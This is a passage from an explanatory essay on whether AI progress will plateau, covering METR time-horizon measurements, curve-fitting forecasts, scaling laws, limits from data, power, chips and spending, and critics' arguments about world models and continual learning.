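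Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether tasks get harder for AI with length as steadily as the formula assumes. They replaced the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible curve shared by all 26 systems in the data. The curve and the line agreed over most of the range, but between about 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat, meaning that 30-minute tasks were hardly harder for AI than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how the curve continues beyond the longest tasks in the suite. If it flattens again, the horizon could rise sharply with little real progress, and if it steepens, the horizon could stall while systems keep improving.

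The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, does not measure capability in human time. It combines many benchmarks by giving each system a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen so that systems do well on benchmarks whose difficulty is below their capability. The index covers far more than software, but its units have no meaning outside it. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, but nobody knows how many hours of human work that difference represents.

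The choice of unit affects what counts as a plateau. A time horizon that doubles every few months grows exponentially when measured in minutes but linearly when measured in doublings. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects that some charts offered as evidence of exponential progress show logistic curves. Scores on any single benchmark have to level off eventually because the test caps them at 100%.

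### The Wharton forecast

METR had tried fitting an S-curve to its own data and concluded that the inflection point was far in the future. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI might already be past it. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 systems that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025. The best horizons at that time were a little under two hours. A logistic curve is at half its maximum at its inflection point, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours.

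METR had already measured a system above that ceiling. In January, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last system in the fit, at 320 minutes. Even the 20% correction would leave that estimate above four hours, though the comparison isn't exact because METR had also changed its task suite. METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, later gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and at least 16 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in a list of S-curves that people saw too early.

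Ge and colleagues fitted the curve by minimising squared error in minutes, which helps to explain the miss. A curve that gives 6 minutes for a system with a horizon of 2 is wrong by a factor of three but adds only 16 to the total, while one that gives 150 minutes for a horizon of 170 is wrong by about an eighth and adds 400. The result therefore depended almost entirely on the few most recent systems, covering about a year. METR fits the logarithms, so that equal proportional errors count equally. The logistic curve had a squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR's curve was not designed to minimise squared error in minutes, and neither figure tests a curve on data left out of the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

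Their second, more substantial model treats a system's horizon as the product of the base model's quality and the boost from reasoning training, each with its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast was about the same as METR's exponential until July 2026 and plateaued soon afterwards.

Starting from the 214-minute time horizon that METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling every seven months leads to about seven hours by March 2026. METR tested Mythos that month and found a horizon of at least 16 hours, so the exponential forecast also missed, by being too low. That supports the paper's more modest point that forecasts from these data are fragile. The paper describes continued exponential improvement as plausible and doesn't claim to offer a rigorous forecast of its own, but the title of its conference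 version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes a stronger claim.

Epoch AI ran a better test by fitting several candidate curves to four measures of capability and comparing how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures, including Epoch's own index and the logarithm of METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. This is good evidence about the recent past, but it can't locate a maximum, for the reason shown in the table of curves.

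### When the tests run out

METR's chart stopped in May 2026 with Mythos because METR's test suite had almost no tasks hard enough for the model. The longest task took people about 30 hours, and METR called any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

Suppose five tasks take 30 hours each and β is 1. A system with a true horizon of 100 hours has an 85% chance on each task and a 44% chance of solving all five. If it solves all five, the suite can't distinguish it from a system with a horizon of 1,000 hours. A flat line at the top of the chart would then show only that the suite had no harder tasks, and it would look the same whether or not progress had reached a real plateau above that level.

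Neither the task horizon nor the Epoch index shows a plateau. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On the Epoch index, GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is close to the average rise of about 14 points a year that Epoch reports since September 2024.

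There is also some evidence of faster progress inside one laboratory, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used data on unreleased systems. Its main figure, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that progress on Anthropic's own index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

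A few points on a growth curve can fit either a one-off jump or a lasting acceleration, which have very different implications for 2036. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public systems could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the unreleased systems rule this out.

All these measures favour tasks that a computer can mark. METR's November update added some tasks that depend on judgement, and the systems did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

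Time horizons are also lower on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to the midpoints of these groups gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, though this estimate is shaky because it rests on only two points for each date. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the benchmark charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He has a strong case about the length of the horizon, since a working week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. He also says that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations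 implied, but slower growth is still some way from a plateau.

### Changes of method inside a smooth trend

Even a perfectly smooth growth curve can combine the contributions of several methods, as the airspeed record did. Ge and colleagues prove a simple version of this by multiplying several logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. At first, each curve and their product grow exponentially. Each time a curve passes its inflection point, the product's growth rate loses that curve's contribution. With three curves, the rate falls in steps from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 times the initial rate of a single curve. In this model, growth stays steady only if new components arrive about as fast as old ones flatten.

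METR's trend covers text pretraining, training on human ratings and reasoning training, and its growth got faster after 2024. It therefore supports continued progress but is much weaker evidence that any one training recipe will last. Extrapolating it for ten years assumes that researchers will keep finding new components, but the curve doesn't show why they would.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for the components of another smooth trend, the fall in computation needed to train a language model to a given level. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. The paper defines the gain from a new method as f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old one achieves with C operations.

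In one study, researchers first changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser, the normalisation or the way the network encodes word order. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from the transformer itself, gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

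They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, the measurements give these gains:

| Source | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
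| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

A single change of architecture in 2017 accounts for nearly three quarters of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. That share is measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

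That figure depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the study had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 computing budget is more than a million times the computation at which the fits begin. Small errors in the slopes grow over that range, although the two largest sources still accounted for most of the total when the researchers varied the difference in slope by 25% either way. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM, and there is little research on LSTMs at scale. The study didn't test improvements in data, and the earlier estimate is 6.5 times its total. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning training.

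If the result holds, it weakens small trials as an early warning of replacement, since the best successor might look only slightly better, or even worse, until somebody trains it at great expense. It also changes what a smooth efficiency trend means. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers of the same design, trained with budgets that grow as fast as they have in the past. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. The apparent yearly progress comes from one old invention and a growing budget, and it would end when the budget stopped growing.

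## Limits set by compute, power, data and money

The growing budgets behind these trends pay for chips, electricity and data, none of which can multiply every year forever. An argument that a shortage will prevent transformative AI has to specify the input, the level at which a shortage would stop progress, and the date when developers will reach that level. It also needs reasons why developers can't substitute something else and why transformative AI would require more than that level allows. Most published arguments include an input and a date, but few show that transformative AI would require more than the limit allows. Without that step, developers could build transformative AI before the shortage stops progress, even if the predicted date is right.

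### The price of a lower error

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its compute, meaning the amount of computation that goes into training it. The standard one comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average error per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible error, which remains for any model because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a sentence beginning "My sister's name is" will continue. The other two terms are the extra errors from limited model size and limited data. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

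"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives a formula for predicting a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. Its model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula predicts an error of 1.94, or 0.25 above the irreducible level. One way to halve that excess is to halve both the term for parameters and the term for data. This takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters and 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as much data. Compute rises by the product, about 91-fold. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14% to 16%, and under the formula it can never exceed 18%.

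Each equal drop in error also takes more compute than the one before. Removing a quarter of Chinchilla's excess error means multiplying compute by 6.5. Removing the second quarter means multiplying that total by 14, and removing the third means multiplying again by 91. No finite amount of compute would remove all of the last quarter.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving the error takes a million times as much compute. His figure is much higher than the one for halving only the reducible error because it refers to the whole error. It matches an earlier OpenAI scaling law, in which the whole error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

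On either figure, steady gains require exponentially growing inputs. But a scaling law doesn't set a limit on what AI can do. The irreducible error limits only how well a model can predict text, and nobody knows which abilities a model will have at a given level of error.

### Thompson's benchmarks

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) used rising costs to forecast a limit. It argued that, in theory, a model's error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes four times the data. If the network has to grow in step with the data, it also needs four times the parameters, and therefore 16 times the compute.

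"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" collected results from 1,058 papers and found that progress had taken much more compute than the theoretical minimum. On ImageNet, halving the error rate took about 2^9, or 512, times the compute, with a range of 128 to about 15,000 times because the exponent was uncertain. The paper also estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute.

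The best ImageNet error rate in the data for "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" was 11.5%, from a system that cost about $1 million to train. Extending the trend, the paper calculates that an error rate of 5% would cost $100 billion and 1% would cost $10^20. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well and put the cost of 5% at $10^19. In object detection, lowering the error from 46.7% to 30% would cost $10^15, several times what the world produces in a year. The paper treats such spending as unlikely and concludes that either developers would find far more efficient methods, inside or outside deep learning, or progress would stall.

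The ImageNet projection held up reasonably well. Google's CoCa model had an error rate of 9% in 2022, still well above 5%, and some of that error came from wrong labels in the test itself. The projection for object detection was far too pessimistic. In 2023 a system called Co-DETR reduced the error to 34%. The fitted curve implied that this would take millions of times the compute of the best earlier system and cost trillions of dollars, which it plainly didn't.

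More importantly, progress on these benchmarks mattered little for what AI became. Developers invested in language models, which became useful without anybody reaching 5% error on ImageNet. The $100 billion that seemed prohibitive in 2020 is about a tenth of what companies now spend on AI chips and data centres in a year. Thompson and colleagues named a limiting input and quantified it, but they left the date vague, expected substitutes and gave no reason why any important ability required those benchmark scores. They were right that training costs would keep rising steeply, but they underestimated how much companies would pay.

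### The supply of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. The 2024 revision estimated that between 2026 and 2032, on current trends, developers would train models on datasets as large as the whole stock of public human text, or slightly earlier if they overtrained them. Overtraining means using more data than the compute budget strictly calls for, which makes a smaller and cheaper model perform better.

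The estimate changed partly because the usable stock of text grew. Researchers had learned that carefully filtered web pages could train a model as well as books and other curated text, and that text could be reused. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same data were nearly as good as new data, but that many more passes added little benefit.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates that the indexed web contains around 500 trillion tokens, about 30 times as many as the largest known training set at the time. A developer who follows Hoffmann's advice increases model size in proportion to data, so training on 30 times the data would take 30 times the parameters and 900 times the compute. Compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would need the whole indexed web in about five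 years, or around 2029.

Images, audio and video might triple the supply of training data. Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, could add far more. The most successful example is reasoning training, in which a model learns from its own correct solutions, so using compute produces more data. According to Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, this could allow compute to keep growing even if the supply of human-made data grows much more slowly.

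The method works best where a program can check the answer. Human text may still be the limit for skills such as literary judgement, which a program cannot check. The amount of data a model needs also depends on how efficiently the method learns, and people learn from far less text. But the period in which Villalobos and colleagues expected human text to run out began in 2026, and the main measures of capability show no plateau. They specified an input, a level and a date for the limit, but substitutes for human text have so far been good enough to avoid it.

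### Power, chips and delay

In a 2024 report, Epoch examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Epoch estimated how large a run each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, in operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
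| Power, drawn from several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million times |

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 chips. Each needed 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would require 5,000 times as much compute. Better chips should reduce the power per operation fourfold, and less precise arithmetic should halve it again. Training for three times as long would cut the power needed to a third. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama (5,000 divided by 4 × 2 × 3), or about 6 gigawatts. American power stations produced 477 gigawatts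 on average in 2023.

Buying more chips does not eliminate latency, because gradient descent has to finish one update before it starts the next. If the chips sit in data centres around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop, signals take at least 110 milliseconds per update, which limits a 300-day run to about 240 million updates. Developers can process more tokens in each update, but beyond a certain point the extra tokens improve the model little. Even so, Epoch's range for the latency limit is mostly above its ranges for power and chips.

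Epoch expected power to limit training first, followed by chips. Developers can spend more to get power, since by 2030 powering the chips should still cost only about 40% as much as the chips themselves, but delays are harder to shorten with money. In the United States, a new transmission line typically takes about ten years to complete, and new power stations have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, though, so a power shortage would probably delay larger training runs rather than stop them permanently.

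Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI, working with the Electric Power Research Institute, estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported that, if the trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would need two million chips and 9 gigawatts, and would cost $200 billion.

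Construction has kept up so far. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. AI worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. AI chips also need fast, specialised memory, and in 2024 Epoch AI named its production as one of the main constraints on chip output. Memory makers had by then sold nearly all their output until 2026.

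The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, faster than the supply of chips. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees weak evidence of a further slowdown. In 2025, *AI in 2030* estimated that a single leading training run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and capacity 2.3-fold, as that report projected, the share nearly doubles each year and passes 70% in 2030, leaving little room for runs to keep outgrowing the supply of chips.

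### Why compute growth has to slow

The same thing could happen to whole companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world total.

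To keep compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with cheaper chips. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2034, about equal to today's world output.

The companies that pay for most of this have less room to increase their spending than they did. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4. In June 2026, Epoch projected that by the third quarter five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would together be spending more than their operations brought in. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

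Either AI becomes productive enough to pay for a much larger expansion, or the growth of compute slows around the end of the decade. This is the basis for the claim that transformative AI will either come soon or take considerably longer. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it limits the speed of progress, and a slowdown in compute would not bring progress to a halt.

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has just tripled in a year and spending then stays flat, while each dollar buys 30% more compute every year. If no chips wear out, the stock still grows 1.9-fold in the next year, 1.6-fold in the year after and 1.5-fold in the third. But if capabilities depend on the logarithm of compute, they improve much more slowly at 1.5-fold annual growth than at fourfold. Four years of fourfold growth multiply compute by 256, an increase that takes nearly 14 years at 1.5-fold growth.

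Long construction times could bring the slowdown forward. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors want to see returns from one expansion before they finance the next, and that larger expansions take longer. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but building a data centre takes one or two years, and a new chip factory takes four or five. The essay estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's compute had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

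That slowdown hasn't started. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors have evidently been willing to commit more money before the previous round paid off. But the longest delays come with new chip factories, which a laboratory needs only when its compute costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

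Deep learning could keep its lead under these limits. Rival methods need chips too, and a developer with a fixed supply might use it to improve existing models. Slower growth in compute would make a method that needs less of it more valuable, which could encourage the search for a replacement, but it would also leave less compute for the experiments that might find one.

### Ord's forecast for 2027

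Toby Ord expects trouble sooner, because the kind of scaling behind recent progress is getting expensive. Developers can give reasoning models more compute for reinforcement learning during training, or more compute for *inference*, which lets the finished model reason for longer when it answers.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning using charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. The training curve of a later model, o3, and comparisons between o3 and GPT-5 fitted the same pattern.

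Ord combined this with earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took roughly a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. A developer would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to get a similar gain.

Scaling up reinforcement learning looked cheap at first because it made up so little of the cost of training. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the total training cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI suggested that it had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought that the leading laboratories could still afford a further increase of 10 or 100 times, after which the cheap gains would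 end, leaving longer reasoning, which costs money every time somebody uses the model.

In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicted a bit of slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He expected progress to continue, and guessed that scaling would be perhaps half as important as before. The main capability measures rose quickly through 2026 and don't show even the small slowdown. He had warned that they might not, since charts such as METR's leave out what a system costs to run. His main prediction, of appreciable slowing from 2027, is still untested.

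Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes two parts of the argument. It describes the 10,000-fold figure as a slope read from a few points on charts with unnumbered axes, and it cites a study in which a better training method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also found that methods differ greatly, in experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours. But they fitted the results with S-shaped curves, and some changes to the training method only made performance reach the same maximum sooner, so better methods can postpone Ord's problem without removing it.

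Epoch also replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch estimates that costs generally fall roughly five- to tenfold a year, but cautions that small models trained to imitate large ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

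Cheaper inference weakens Ord's claim about the lasting burden on users more than his forecast for the frontier. It makes last year's abilities affordable, but new abilities still appear first in expensive systems. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the past gain in training efficiency depended on growing budgets, so efficiency would improve more slowly once budgets stopped growing, when developers would need those gains most.

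Laboratories could also find something new to scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit" from time to time, as it did when laboratories moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes him and replies that the change matters because the two kinds of learning scale very differently. Ord accepts that another such change could happen but has no way to predict it.

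A participant in the discussion thread argued that companies can afford AI's growing cost if its value grows as fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Customers' willingness to pay for expensive reasoning is the strongest evidence against a slowdown as early as 2027.

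Revenue growth faces the same limit as spending growth, but would reach it later. If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year from that level, it would reach $2.4 trillion in early 2030. For growth to continue much beyond that, AI would have to enlarge the economy, which is close to what transformative AI means. Erdil nevertheless bases a forecast on extrapolating AI revenue.

### How much compute would be enough

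Knowing these limits doesn't establish how much compute transformative AI requires. *AI in 2030* predicts that training runs will grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, but acknowledges uncertainty about how much scaling AGI would take and whether it would also require new algorithms. Without knowing how much compute is needed, nobody can show that growth in compute will end too soon to reach transformative AI.

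Erdil's estimate based on evolution shows roughly how a slowdown would affect when transformative AI arrives. It spreads the compute required evenly over 15 orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in total compute has a one in 15 chance of being the one that is enough. If compute grows fourfold a year, the chance is about 4% a year. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, the chance is about 1.2%. Transformative AI is therefore much more likely to arrive in any given year before 2030 than in any given year afterwards. But the years before 2030 cover only about three of the 15 orders of magnitude, so on these assumptions it would still more probably arrive after the slowdown than before it.

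## Limits claimed for the learning method itself

Slower growth in compute delays transformative AI only if more compute would otherwise have produced it. Several prominent researchers think more compute wouldn't be enough, because today's systems lack an ability that they believe no amount of scaling will supply. Some object only to language models or to the way developers train them, while others doubt deep neural networks in general.

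### What the critics think is missing

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defines this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. With such a model, a machine can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. LeCun told his audience that the industry was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and he called that idea "complete BS". In Seoul that October, he added that any teenager learns to drive in a few hours, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

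LeCun rejects language models except for programming and mathematics, where, as he explained in Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. For the physical world he proposes an architecture called JEPA. If someone balances a pen on their hand and lets go, anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. A network that must predict every pixel of the next video frame therefore wastes computation on details that nobody could predict. JEPA turns each frame into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary instead. It is still a deep neural network that learns by gradient descent, so LeCun's alternative to language models remains a form of deep learning.

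The claim that language models have no world model is too strong. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of nearly every square from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, so it is much more like mathematics than like driving.

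Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson encouraged many developers to scale up language models, but he doesn't think the models follow its advice. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn what a person would say in a given situation, whereas intelligence means acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. He also argued that they have no goal in the outside world, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel objected that a model trained to solve olympiad problems does have a goal. Sutton replied that mathematics means working out the consequences of known rules, while an agent in the real world has to discover what its actions will do.

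That November, in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever made the narrower complaint that today's models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and expects the current approach to improve for some time and then "peter out". But he blames the training recipe rather than deep learning itself. When Patel wondered whether a certain kind of learning might be too hard for a network, Sutskever answered that there was "nothing deep learning can't do".

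Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it", he said, and he thought that fixing this and other gaps would take about a decade. Patel had already called continual learning a huge bottleneck in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Both men are describing current language models, and a fix could leave deep learning, and even the transformer, in place.

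Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable on problems that go beyond their training data, and he repeated the argument in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025). He proposes neurosymbolic AI, which would keep deep learning as one component. Sublime makes a broader claim in *The AI Race* (2024), calling deep neural networks poor candidates for any AGI. Chollet argues that language models mostly reapply patterns from training and adapt badly to new problems. He made a test of this, ARC-AGI, which has a longer record than any of the other claims.

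Several of these critics have a financial stake in being right. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised more than $1 billion to develop world models, Sutton co-founded a company to build agents that learn from experience, and Sutskever runs one that is pursuing his ideas about generalisation. Defenders of language models usually have a stake too, so this is a reason to examine the arguments more closely and give less weight to who makes them.

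### Why learning stops at release

A language model's weights don't change while people use it. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital conversation with the two co-founders, Sutton found it odd that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from something that no longer learns.

During use, a model's attention can draw on anything in its context, the text of the current conversation, so the model can pick up a new word or follow a correction a few lines later. When the conversation ends, that text is lost unless other software saves it. Memory tools do this by writing notes to a file and adding the relevant ones to later conversations.

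Notes can replace much of what a human colleague would remember, such as names, preferences and past decisions. They are less useful for skills that people can't put into words. Patel asked language models to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips from his interviews, and rated them five out of ten. He could rewrite the instructions, but he couldn't coach the models over several months as he would a human editor. Context also fills up. If a job produces 10,000 tokens an hour (an invented figure), a working year of 2,000 hours produces 20 million, which is 20 times the capacity of a one-million-token context.

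Continuing to train a model on whatever it encounters can destroy what it already knows. For example, a model that computes ax₁ + bx₂, with both weights equal to 1, correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). If a user then trains it to give 3 for the input (1, 0), gradient descent raises a to 3 but leaves b unchanged, because b is multiplied by zero. The model now gives the right answer for the new input but 4 for the old one. Training on both examples together would have led gradient descent to a = 3 and b = −1, which give the right answer for both inputs.

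Training a network on something new can erase what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The problem is worse in large networks, where each weight contributes to many skills. Developers avoid it by taking small steps and training on large batches of varied examples. Javed said that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, already updates some of its models this way, using data from many users at once. But he wants to teach his own copy something specific, and a single user doesn't generate a large, varied batch.

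Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable". He would have the network learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights would barely change in response to a new example. He would also keep adding units with random weights, because a network uses up the variety it starts with. Javed doubts that developers could add these changes to an existing model, so they would have to train a new one from scratch. Sutton and Javed call the goal "continual deep learning", so even Sutton's replacement for language models is a deep neural network.

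It is less clear how much the gap matters. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make it pointless for laboratories to train them in advance on every piece of office software, or they won't, in which case AGI isn't imminent. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site replied that something other than the inability to learn on the job usually holds models back. The commenter thought that when models failed at programming tasks that take people three hours, it was typically because they were bad agents or got confused.

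Progress since then supports the commenter. The longest time horizons METR has measured rose from about two hours in mid-2025 to at least 16 hours in 2026, though the models' weights stayed frozen during every task. Learning on the job evidently wasn't the main obstacle to work of that length. It probably matters more in a job that lasts for years, where most of an employee's value comes from what they have learned there.

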